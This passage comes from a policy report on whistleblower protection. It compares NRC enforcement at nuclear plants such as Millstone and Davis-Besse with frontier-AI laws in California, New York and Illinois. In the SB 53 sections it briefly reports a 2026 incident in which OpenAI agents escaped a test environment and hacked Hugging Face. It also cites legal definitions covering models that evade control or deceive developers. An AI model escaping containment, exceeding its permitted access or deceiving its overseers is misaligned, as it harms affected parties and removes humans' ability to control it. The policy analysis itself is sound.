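In return, the NRC agreed to take no further enforcement action over the incident, which spared the company a fine. It also promised not to count the case against the company when setting future fines, which had some value because the NRC is more lenient toward a site with no recent serious enforcement action. The company also avoided a long dispute and had a say in the measures it had to carry out.

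The NRC also gained from the agreement. Within about four months of first notifying the company of the apparent violation, it got specific actions with binding deadlines, which it did not get in the Wolf Creek case. It avoided the risk of a contested case like the later one against TVA, in which a licensing board threw out most of the charges.

The Point Beach order's weakness is that most of its terms require activities rather than results. A company could hold every training session and complete every survey on time while its employees remained afraid to speak up. The new survey would at least have given the NRC evidence of this, but the order set no score the company had to reach.

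Confirmatory orders can also bind companies that do not run a reactor. In 2008 the NRC published one with a security contractor over deliberate misconduct by security officers at the Turkey Point plant in Florida. The contractor's commitments included a new policy on the safety-conscious work environment.

### How the NRC kept Millstone shut

At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the NRC imposed an order without negotiating it first. Since 1991, internal reviews by Northeast Nuclear Energy Company, which ran the plant's three reactors, had repeatedly found that managers failed to resolve problems and tended to punish employees who raised safety concerns. An NRC review group counted an average of 42 allegations a year from the plant, which it took as a sign that the company's own system was not working. The NRC had already cited the company for violations and taken more serious enforcement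 action, but the problems continued.

By the fall of 1996, the company could not run the plant without the regulator's permission. Units 2 and 3 had shut down in February and March because of technical problems, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In June the regulator put all three reactors in Category 3 of its watch list, which meant they could restart only if the commissioners authorized it (NRC, 1998). In August the regulator ordered the company to have outsiders verify its work on design problems.

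The order on employee concerns, the NRC's *EA-96-439* (1996), followed on October 24. The company had 60 days to submit and begin carrying out a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and protecting those who raised them. It had 30 days to propose an independent organization to oversee the plan. The NRC had to approve both the organization and its oversight program. All of this applied before any of the reactors could restart.

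The company proposed Little Harbor Consultants, and the NRC approved it. The order barred anyone who had been directly involved in the activities under review from serving on the oversight team. The team had free access to the site, and its work included surveying employees, reviewing how the company handled concerns, and investigating claims of retaliation where necessary. At least once a quarter, it had to send its findings to the company and the NRC at the same time, so management could not soften them before the regulator saw them. The company had to respond to every recommendation.

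The order also covered workers who took a concern to the consultants. The consultants first had to encourage the worker to tell the company or, failing that, the NRC. If the worker refused to do either, the consultants had to report the concern to the NRC themselves and limit who learned the worker's name.

The NRC had published its policy statement on the safety-conscious work environment five months earlier. For the rest of the industry, the statement remained a nonbinding expectation. At Millstone, the NRC cited it as part of the reason for the order, but the binding duties were to prepare and carry out the plan and to accept the oversight. These duties would become final on November 13, 20 days after the order, unless someone requested a hearing or more time to request one.

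The order described a safety-conscious environment only as the plan's goal. But the oversight would last until the company had shown by its performance that it had corrected the underlying conditions "to the satisfaction of the NRC". That condition and the commissioners' control over the restart made the goal very close to a legal requirement. The goal was also much harder to meet through paperwork alone than the training and survey deadlines at Point Beach.

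Starting in May 1997, the consultants, the company and NRC staff held about a dozen public meetings near the plant, according to an NRC briefing transcript. According to the NRC (1999), the commissioners agreed in May 1998 that the company had improved the work environment enough to support restarting Unit 3. They required Little Harbor to continue its oversight.

The NRC lifted the order in early 1999. By then the company had maintained the improvements for seven months with little help from the consultants, according to a commissioner's vote published by the NRC (1999). The commissioner still supported keeping the consultants because of a recent inspector general's report and the amount of work due at the site. The consultants continued their oversight after the order ended, and NRC staff also inspected the work environment themselves. NEAC, Connecticut's nuclear advisory council, recorded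 that Unit 2 began powering up that May, after the commissioners had voted to approve its restart.

Nearly 19 months passed between the order and the commissioners' agreement that the workplace was ready for the restart of Unit 3. At the electricity price assumed earlier, $40 per megawatt-hour, a 1,000-megawatt reactor idle for that long would lose about $549 million in sales. The company also had serious technical problems to fix, so only part of any such loss could be due to how it treated employees. But even 1% of that sum, about $5.5 million, is nearly fifteen times today's maximum fine for a single-day violation.

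The NRC did not use this kind of pressure at Palisades in 2026, although Holtec was also waiting to restart a reactor. The difference is understandable, because inspectors found fear in two departments at Palisades, while Millstone had a record of retaliation across the site and years of failed corrections. But it leaves Holtec's workers largely dependent on the company's willingness to act on a request. If the evaluation goes badly, the NRC can still turn that request into an order.

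## Did nuclear enforcement work, and which parts needed a license?

Several troubled plants improved after the NRC intervened, but the available evidence does not show how much of the improvement the NRC caused. The agency's figures count complaints and cases, and the most useful outside review collects examples. Neither compares plants that faced enforcement with similar plants that did not.

### What the case numbers measure

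In April 2001, the NRC published a staff task group's draft report on how the agency handled retaliation complaints (NRC 2001). From 1990 to 2000, the agency received 118 to 208 complaints a year, about 160 on average. It investigated 30% to 55% of them before 1995 and, after putting more effort into these cases, about 60% from 1998. But the number it substantiated each year stayed about the same. Roughly 100 investigations a year typically led to 6 to 10 enforcement actions.

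The task group concluded that retaliation did not appear to be common in the industry. That may be right, but retaliation is hard to prove. The group noted that these cases usually involve conflicting statements and often depend on circumstantial evidence. It also warned against reading much into trends based on so few enforcement actions.

The NRC opened 98 retaliation investigations in fiscal 2000 but only 23 in fiscal 2025, according to its *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. In fiscal 2022 it opened just 10. The decline since fiscal 2000 could mean that employers retaliate less, that fewer workers complain, or that more cases go to mediation first. The annual report does not include the share of retaliation cases that investigators substantiated.

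Figures for a single year are also hard to interpret. The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024* shows that retaliation was the largest category of complaint that year. By the end of April 2025, the agency had not substantiated any of the 2024 complaints, but most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Of those that had closed, 83% ended because the worker withdrew. A worker might withdraw because the complaint was weak, because they had found a new job, or because the process was too stressful.

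The St. Lucie plant in Florida shows how much a count of proven retaliation can miss. Complaints to the NRC from people at the site rose from 4 in 2023 to 20 in 2024. Six of the concerns they raised were about retaliation, and the NRC substantiated none of the six. St. Lucie does not appear in the NRC's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received*, which lists complaints since 2022 that contained the basic elements of a retaliation case.

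But an NRC team interviewed about 75 people in the plant's operations department and found that senior managers' behavior had created a chilled workplace. Most of the operators, who run the reactor, said they would not take nuclear safety concerns to their own managers.

Quad Cities, in Illinois, also had enough complaints in 2024 to trigger a closer review. Inspectors spoke to 179 people there and judged the work environment adequate. The complaint counts helped the NRC decide where to look, but it had to interview workers to find out whether they were afraid to speak up.

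### Davis-Besse and the plants that improved

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, makes the broadest case for the NRC's approach. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (Lochbaum 2017) reviews nine instances over two decades in which the NRC intervened over a plant's safety culture. The two worst were at Millstone and at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio.

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking cooling water had corroded nearly six inches of metal in the head of the reactor vessel, leaving only a quarter of an inch. Lochbaum argues that if that layer had failed, the accident could have been worse than the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection of the area because of the cost and the pressure to restart the reactor.

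At Millstone, workers kept quiet because they feared retaliation. Workers at Davis-Besse did report problems, but the NRC found that managers left them uncorrected for long periods. A ban on retaliation would have done little to help, because the company could ignore its workers without punishing them. So a speak-up requirement also needs to oblige companies to deal with the concerns workers raise.

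The NRC missed the warning signs too. It considered Davis-Besse one of the safest plants in its region, and perhaps in the country, and moved inspection resources elsewhere.

The reactor stayed shut for two years. The NRC eventually fined the owner $5.45 million, then a record, for the safety problems that had built up. It allowed the reactor to restart in March 2004 on the condition that the owner hire an independent firm to assess the plant's safety culture every year for at least five years. The outage cost much more than the fine. According to Lochbaum, the owners of Millstone and Davis-Besse paid more than $100 million for repairs while their reactors earned nothing.

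Lochbaum judged the NRC's interventions "both successful and sustainable", except at the Zion plant in Illinois, which closed too soon to tell. The owners had all the information the NRC had and more, but did not act until the agency pushed them. This is good evidence that some companies need outside pressure to notice a problem their employees already know about.

The evidence that the improvements lasted is weaker. Lochbaum points out that later safety problems at Millstone, Davis-Besse and the South Texas Project came from causes such as poor maintenance, deficient procedures and faulty equipment. But poor maintenance can result from ignoring the people who do it. Lochbaum also does not compare surveys from before and after each intervention. The NRC tended to step in when a plant was at its worst, so some improvement was likely anyway. At Millstone and Davis-Besse, the owners were also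 repairing equipment during the interventions, under pressure to restart their reactors.

Lochbaum had no obvious motive to flatter the NRC, since the review's main argument is that the agency's own staff were afraid to speak up. In 2015, 13% of NRC employees said they could not disclose a suspected violation without fear of reprisal. At Davis-Besse in 2003, 7% of workers said they could not raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The surveys asked different questions, so the higher figure does not prove that the NRC was worse, but the comparison shows how hard it is to say what percentage should count as a failure.

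### Companies with repeated problems

Some companies had trouble again after the NRC intervened. In January 2004 the agency wrote to PSEG about the work environment at Salem and Hope Creek. The company responded by setting up a board of executives to check proposed disciplinary actions, promotions and transfers for signs of retaliation. Five years later, PSEG's security contractor fired Robert Scull, and a jury found the firing was retaliation. Lochbaum does not discuss Scull's case.

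At St. Lucie, too, the NRC's penalties for the 2017 retaliation did not prevent senior managers from creating a chilled work environment in the operations department by 2024. The later case involved a different department and different behavior, so the penalties may still have discouraged the kind of retaliation they punished.

The NRC sent TVA a letter in 2016 about a chilled workplace at its Watts Bar plant, and TVA accepted a binding order in 2017. From January 2022 to June 2026, TVA's three nuclear plants accounted for 14 of the 88 retaliation complaints that the NRC listed as having the basic elements of a case. That is about 16%, although TVA runs fewer than one in ten of the country's reactors. These are complaints rather than findings, and workers at a company that the NRC has already investigated may be more willing to report.

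The repeated problems are evidence that one fine or order cannot permanently fix a company. They do not show that enforcement had no effect, because nobody knows how these companies would have behaved without it. A better test would give the same survey at similar plants before and after enforcement, include some plants that the NRC did not act against, and follow all of them for years, through changes of management.

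### Can a regulator order a culture?

A common objection to speak-up requirements is that workplace culture consists largely of what employees believe will happen to them, and a regulator cannot order people to believe something. A company may not know how to comply with such an order, and an inspector may not know how to prove a breach.

Industry representatives wanted the NRC to leave individual retaliation cases to the Labor Department and focus on the general work environment, but they did not want a rule requiring a good one. The NRC's 2001 task group replied that, without a rule, a poor environment would be difficult to inspect and "nearly impossible to enforce" against. But it also recommended against a rule, because developing and enforcing one would take too much effort. It preferred to keep investigating individual cases, partly because each one sends a message to the rest of the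 workforce.

Its reasoning applies mainly to a general duty to have a good culture. A regulator can still order specific conduct that affects whether people speak up. In 1998, after finding that a supervisor at the South Texas Project had retaliated against four workers, the NRC ordered the owner to assess the plant's safety culture periodically and to consider employees' input in their supervisors' annual appraisals. An inspector can check whether a company has done both, and the second gives supervisors a personal reason to listen.

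An authority could similarly require an AI developer to answer safety concerns by a deadline, have someone independent review the dismissal of anyone who had raised one, and let outsiders survey its staff. Like the Point Beach order, these measures would not guarantee that employees speak up, so the authority would also need to continue its oversight until the results satisfied it, as at Millstone. The objection is therefore a good reason not to fine a company for a vague failure of culture, but a much weaker one against ordering specific changes and continuing to measure whether they work.

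Enforcement can also make ordinary management harder. Industry representatives told the task group that supervisors had become reluctant to deal with poor performance by anyone who had ever raised a concern. The group did not measure how often this happened, but the TVA case shows why a manager might worry. An AI law could reduce the problem by stating clearly what an employer must prove to justify a dismissal.

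### The NRC's program in 2026

The NRC is now reducing some of the inspection work that helps it find these problems. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) recorded the commissioners' approval of changes to reactor inspections on March 25. The changes cut the resources for safety inspections by about 38%, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). In an NRC press release (2026), Chairman Ho Nieh said the changes "right-size" oversight and reflect the industry's high safety performance.

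The cuts affect the team inspection of how a plant finds and corrects its problems. The NRC used to send four inspectors every two years. It will now send two every three years, and they will concentrate on the plant's corrective action program. NRC staff had proposed merging the inspection into smaller annual reviews, but the commissioners kept it separate.

The NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R)* (2026), the inspection procedure that took effect on September 1, still includes checking for a safety-conscious work environment as an objective, but it budgets only 64 to 81 hours per site for the team's visit every three years. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, a set of slides by NRC engineers Obadina and Siwy, lists problems with the "free flow of information" as an optional subject for the annual reviews.

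In June 2024, inspectors at St. Lucie interviewed 12 people from four departments outside operations and concluded that workers felt free to raise concerns. Only a separate evaluation, with about 75 more interviews, established how bad things were in operations. A smaller team that visits less often will have fewer chances to find a problem confined to one department.

The NRC still plans to keep at least two full-time resident inspectors at every operating reactor, and they may hear about a problem between team visits. But the agency may not require them at the next generation of reactors.

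The NRC has also reorganized the staff who handle retaliation cases. Its *Changes Ahead* page describes a new Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector, which combines inspection staff from headquarters and the regions. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission’s Strategic Direction* (2026) describes a plan under which the Office of Enforcement stops being a separate office. Its enforcement and allegations staff move either to the new office or to the one that oversees nuclear materials, and the Office of Investigations becomes a division. The NRC acknowledged that it would lose some efficiency without a central enforcement office, but it expected strong oversight to keep decisions consistent.

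Consistency matters because the Office of Enforcement used to lead every retaliation case. When the plan came out, Morgan Lewis found it unclear where the day-to-day enforcement work would go. The program has nonetheless continued, and the NRC sent the Palisades letter in October, after its target date for completing the reorganization. It is too early to tell whether the changes will make the agency slower or less likely to act.

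### Which powers depend on the license

The NRC's powers over retaliation and the work environment come partly from statutes and partly from the license. Its inspectors' regular presence at the plants makes both kinds of power more effective. The balance between statute and license differs among the five enforcement tasks.

| Task | What the NRC mainly relies on | What an authority without a license would need |
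|---|---|---|
| **Setting a duty** | Statute for the ban on retaliation; orders for wider duties at particular companies | A law, contract or binding promise that contains the duty |
| **Detecting trouble** | Complaints, legal power to investigate, and inspectors on site | Protected reporting channels and a right to enter, interview staff and see records |
| **Sanctioning a breach** | Statute for fines; the license for shutdowns | Power to impose or seek penalties large enough to matter |
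| **Ordering changes** | Orders that modify the license, and control over restarts | A court order, a settlement or a statutory power to issue orders |
| **Checking that they last** | Repeated inspections of a company that still needs its license | A monitor with access for several years, and a penalty for slipping back |

The ban on retaliation does not need a license, because a legislature can apply it to any employer. But the NRC's experience shows that a ban also needs a penalty that someone has the power to impose. Congress passed an express ban in 1978, but NRC staff believed that they could not fine a company for breaking that law alone. In 1982 the agency adopted its own rule under the Atomic Energy Act, so that a breach could lead to a fine. An AI law that bans retaliation without saying who can penalize it may have the same gap.

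Detection is more complicated, as a dispute at the Callaway plant in Missouri showed. In 1977 a construction worker there claimed that a contractor had fired him for raising a safety issue with an NRC inspector. Union Electric, which was building the plant, refused to let the NRC investigate, arguing that the firing was a labor matter. The NRC had no rule on retaliation against construction workers, but a licensing board held that the Atomic Energy Act gave the agency enough authority. The board suspended Union Electric's construction permits until the company allowed the investigation, and in 1979 an appeal board agreed that the agency could investigate and act.

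The right to investigate Callaway came from a statute, but the threat to its permits gave the company a strong financial reason not to refuse. An authority without that threat could ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but a company could delay the investigation by fighting it. A law could also allow regular inspections without a license by giving inspectors the right to enter. Paying for enough inspections may be harder, since even the NRC, which has licensing powers, is cutting back on them.

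Fines are the clearest example of a nuclear enforcement power that reaches companies without a license. In January 1998 the NRC cited Five Star Products and Construction Products Research, which supplied safety-related parts and services to the nuclear industry, for retaliating against an employee who had raised safety concerns. Neither company held an NRC license. The NRC gave the violation its highest severity level but imposed no fine.

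At the time, the agency's rules banned retaliation by contractors but did not expressly provide for fining them. Another unlicensed company was fighting the NRC in court over the agency's power to impose such fines, so the NRC put off changing the rules until that case settled. The 2001 task group recommended the change, and the NRC (2007) made it in a rule that took effect that December, nearly ten years after the Five Star case.

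The rule relies on section 234 of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the NRC fine "any person" who violates certain requirements. The Act defines "person" to include companies and other organizations, whether or not they hold a license. An AI law could likewise make any company that trains a sufficiently powerful model subject to penalties for violations.

The 2007 rule is only partial evidence that enforcement can work without licensing. The NRC can fine a contractor for retaliation only if, when the employee raised the concern, the contractor was working for a license holder, a license applicant, or the government-created corporation that then enriched uranium. Five Star didn't need a license, but its customers did. The NRC also said it would generally keep taking action against license holders for their contractors' retaliation.

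Ordering changes depends more on the license. At Point Beach, the NRC made the company's promises binding by modifying its reactor licenses. At Millstone and Davis-Besse, it could keep the reactors shut until it was satisfied. The order it published with a security contractor in 2008 suggests that commitments can also bind a company without a reactor license, but the contractor had agreed to them. To force changes on an unwilling AI developer, an authority would need a court or a new statutory power. A large customer could also require changes by contract, as the government does at nuclear weapons sites run by private companies.

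Checking that changes last may be the hardest part of nuclear enforcement to copy. A court can appoint a monitor for a few years, but the company knows when the monitor will leave. A nuclear operator still needs the NRC's permission to run its plant after an order ends, and the NRC's resident inspectors remain on site. An AI developer that needs no license may have less reason to maintain its changes once the authority closes the case.

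## What can state attorneys general do to an AI developer?

Several states now have laws for the most capable AI models, and their attorneys general can seek penalties for breaches. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, came first, and other states copied much of it. It lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation of its safety and disclosure rules. It also bans retaliation against some workers, but this penalty does not apply to retaliation.

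California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

Outsiders cannot always tell which companies these are. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, published in January 2026, the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, counted only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers and only OpenAI as a large one. The number has probably grown since, but developers do not have to state in their required public reports how much computing power a model used. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether outsiders could verify who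 meets them.

### Which workers can report what

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures someone, and some thefts of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. LawAI points out that a court could read the definition of a covered employee broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to include only the team that handles catastrophic risks.

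The law's two definitions of a critical safety incident give some support to the broad reading. Unauthorized access to model weights triggers the company's duty to report only if it results in death or injury, but the definition that determines which employees are protected also covers access that results in damage to or loss of property. A security engineer who guards the weights against theft therefore has a reasonable claim to protection.

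A covered employee can report that the developer has broken SB 53's safety and disclosure rules. The employee can also report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer hasn't broken any law. Either way, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report but does not have to be right.

A risk is catastrophic only if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

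- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, the employee can take the report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include journalists. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI thinks the term may exclude members of Congress.

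Employees outside the covered group can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or to someone at the company with authority to deal with it. Because SB 53 gave AI companies new legal duties, this older law now also protects employees who report suspected violations of those duties.

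Suppose a large developer's product engineer, who has no safety duties, concludes that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the company has followed all its rules, section 1102.5 does not protect the engineer for telling the attorney general, although a covered colleague could report the same danger with protection. If the company had skipped a test its published safety framework required, the law would protect both of them for reporting the omission.

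### What large developers must provide

Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting workplace notices or by writing to them once a year. A developer also may not use a policy or contract to stop these employees from making protected reports, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains.

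Large developers must also provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in a report.

California goes further than the NRC's general expectations by requiring a reporting channel and setting deadlines for feedback. The quarterly report also makes it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't told.

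But SB 53 does not expressly require the company to fix anything. Managers at an AI company could leave problems unfixed, as managers at Davis-Besse did, while sending accurate monthly updates saying that nothing had changed. The updates also go only to the person who made the report, so they would not have reassured the test engineer's colleagues in the earlier example.

LawAI also notes that a covered employee may use the anonymous channel in good faith, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause to believe that the report reveals a danger or violation. An employee with an honest but weakly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identified them and retaliated. SB 53 does not explicitly stop a company from trying to identify who reported, which would be easier if few employees were covered.

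### The $1 million penalty and the $10,000 fine

SB 53's safety and disclosure rules are in the Business and Professions Code, while its whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code. The $1 million penalty is in the Business and Professions Code and applies only to listed breaches by large developers. LawAI puts the maximum fine for breaking the whistleblower rules at $10,000 per violation, under section 1102.5.

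| Breach | Maximum penalty | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to publish or send a required safety document | $1 million | Attorney general, through a court |
| Making a prohibited false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or the company's safety framework | $1 million | Attorney general, through a court |
| Failing to report a critical safety incident | $1 million | Attorney general, through a court |
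| Failing to follow the company's own safety framework | $1 million | Attorney general, through a court |
| Retaliating against a worker for a protected report | $10,000 | Labor Commissioner |
| Failing to provide the anonymous channel, updates or notices | $10,000 | Labor Commissioner |

The maximum penalty for one misleading statement about a developer's safety framework is $1 million, 100 times the $10,000 maximum fine for a whistleblower violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, or about 17.5 hours of sales, and $10,000 is 0.002%, or about ten and a half minutes.

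These figures are for a company at the threshold. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would take in $10,000 in about six seconds. The NRC's maximum fine for even a single-day violation is about 37 times the California fine for retaliation.

The $1 million penalty could still help a whistleblower indirectly. If a company fires an employee who reported that it skipped a safety test required by its framework, the attorney general could seek up to $1 million for the skipped test, even though the firing itself would bring a much smaller fine. The employee's evidence is therefore valuable, but the penalty does little for someone who warns of a danger that doesn't involve breaking a rule.

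A company might also promise in the framework itself not to punish employees who question its safety procedures. The framework has to describe internal governance practices for carrying out those procedures, and such a promise could reasonably be one of them. If so, retaliation might also be a failure to follow the framework. But the law does not require this promise, and a company worried about the penalty could leave it out.

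### What a worker can ask a court to do

The Labor Code also lets covered employees sue over retaliation themselves, as the National Law Review notes, although only the attorney general can sue for the $1 million penalty. A court can make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees. Lost pay and other damages could cost the company far more than the penalty, especially if it had dismissed a senior researcher.

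The burden of proof resembles the one in nuclear cases. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the company's action, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report.

SB 53's most useful provision for the rest of the workforce may be the one on injunctions, which are court orders to do something or stop doing it. A covered employee can ask for a temporary order before the case ends. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. It must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, as well as the harm to the one who sued, when deciding whether a temporary order is just.

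A judge could order a company to take a dismissed employee back while the case continues, and an appeal would not suspend the order. Reinstatement could come much faster than an NRC fine, which took more than two years at Wolf Creek. The company could still discipline the employee for something unrelated to the claim.

A private suit depends on a worker to start it, probably against an employer with far more money for lawyers. The worker may also mainly want a settlement, which need not change anything for colleagues. The attorney general would be better placed to ask for company-wide changes, such as an independent survey or outside review of dismissals, but SB 53 provides only for civil penalties in the attorney general's cases. California's general law against unlawful business practices allows the attorney general to seek injunctions, and SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact.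 The attorney general might therefore obtain a broader order under that law, although a company would probably contest it.

### Is the law too narrow?

Some of the law's limits were concessions to its opponents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The original $10 million maximum would have equaled about a week's sales for the company with $500 million in revenue. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards.

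Excluding contractors from SB 53's protections matters because AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behavior. A contractor might be the first person to notice a problem and the easiest to drop from the next project. NRC rules covered the contractor's supervisor in the St. Lucie case, but SB 53 would not protect someone in the same position at an AI company unless a court decided that person was legally an employee.

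The threshold for catastrophic risk is also hard to apply before anything has happened. LawAI worries that potential whistleblowers will stay silent because they cannot tell whether a danger is large enough. An employee who foresees 40 deaths has no protection for reporting the risk unless the company is breaking a law. The same is true if hundreds might die in separate incidents, or if the danger is a cyberattack that a human directs with a model's help.

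Two arguments for limiting the protection to covered employees are reasons to give some reports more attention than others, but they do not explain why a company should be free to punish a product engineer or contractor for a warning that turns out to be right. The first, from LawAI, is that people responsible for safety incidents are probably best able to assess the risks, so their reports should be better informed. The second is that a narrow law may spare a state office with little AI expertise from sorting through many weak complaints.

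There is a broader case for SB 53's light approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes a dilemma in which regulating early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society unprotected. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies ways to check it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

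That is a good argument against writing detailed safety standards too early, but it seems to support broader whistleblower protection. A state that relies on companies to describe their own practices needs to hear from employees who know when the description is wrong, and it can protect more of those employees without choosing a technical standard.

The hardest limit to fix may be the lack of clear authority to act on a report. According to LawAI, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a covered employee warns of a serious danger but the company has broken no law. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, also lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior. The attorney general can pass the employee's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. That may help if one of them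 has the power to act, but none of them can withhold a license.

### What the attorney general will hear about

SB 53 does not create inspectors or a new right to enter a developer's offices. The attorney general can use general investigative powers, including subpoenas, but first needs a reason to do so. Most of the information about a company's workplace will have to come from employees.

Covered employees can report through the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. The hotline's own rules require officials to keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during the initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but LawAI criticizes the law for not guaranteeing confidentiality in its external reporting channels. Workers have less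 assurance when officials pass on a report. Officials must then strongly consider the company's trade secrets, but the law does not tell them to give the same weight to the worker's identity.

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* also requires the attorney general, from January 1, 2027, to send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed. The summary must be anonymous and aggregated, and leave out anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality.

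These summaries could become a small version of the NRC's complaint statistics. But the NRC publishes its figures by site, so outsiders could see complaints rising at Palisades. A combined figure for all AI developers would not show which company had a problem. With so few developers, naming the company might expose the employee, so the attorney general may have to publish very little. Investigators in the office could still use the figures, since they could see which company the reports came from.

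California appears to have taken no public enforcement action under SB 53 so far. In one of the most prominent AI incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, argued that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's stricter 2024 bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it.

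The result follows from the definitions of a critical safety incident, most of which require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but the deception must still demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. A 2025 amendment limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm.

If a company has no duty to report a hack, its silence is not a violation that an employee can expose. An employee who told the attorney general about the hack would have whistleblower protection only if they reasonably but mistakenly believed the company had to report it, or could show that the hack revealed a catastrophic risk or some other violation.

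*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes more AI bills that California's legislature passed in 2026. The main additions for frontier developers concern audits. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) lists one law that creates a voluntary system of government-approved auditors and another that sets up a mandatory registry of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited.

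On September 18, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order asking state agencies for recommendations by November 16 on mandatory independent verification, wider incident reporting and auditors embedded in companies. An embedded auditor could do some of the work of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission resident inspector if the auditor could speak to employees privately and report what they said to the state. But a recommendation would not give anyone that access, and new California laws ordinarily take effect the following January.

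### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York aligned its RAISE Act with California's SB 53 a few months after the California law passed, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. But the final version of the RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

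A worker in New York may still have better protection than one in California, because New York's general labor law is broader. LawAI says it covers contractors as well as employees. It also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger threatens only one person. But New York does not require AI companies to provide an anonymous channel, send updates or inform directors. An ideal state law would combine New York's general protections with the procedures in SB 53.

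Illinois comes closer to that combination. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, most of which takes effect on January 1, 2027, copies California's covered-employee definition, anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly reports. California's SB 53 already requires the channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents it as an advance on California. Penalties for safety and disclosure breaches follow New York's scale. As in California, the list of breaches does not include retaliation.

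Illinois's general Whistleblower Act protects any employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger does not have to be one that could kill dozens of people. The state's new AI law amended the act to also protect reports that a company has violated the AI law. According to the National Law Review, employees can sue under the act, a court can award them a $10,000 civil penalty, and the attorney general can also bring a case.

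The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867* also defines retaliation more broadly than the nuclear statute does. It covers any employer action that could dissuade a reasonable worker from reporting. This is close to the test the licensing board rejected in the TVA case, so an employee sent home on full pay for 83 days would have a much stronger claim in Illinois.

The Illinois AI law has a filing requirement that is closer to registration than to a nuclear license. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without paying a fee and filing a current disclosure statement that identifies the company, its owners and its contacts. The law gives the state no express power to refuse the filing because a company treats its employees badly. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

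Large developers in Illinois must also hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The auditors will check compliance with the safety and disclosure rules and assess the company's internal controls. The whistleblower rules are in a different section, so the law does not require the auditors to test the anonymous channel or interview employees about whether they would use it. A small amendment could add that work to the audits, which companies already have to pay for.

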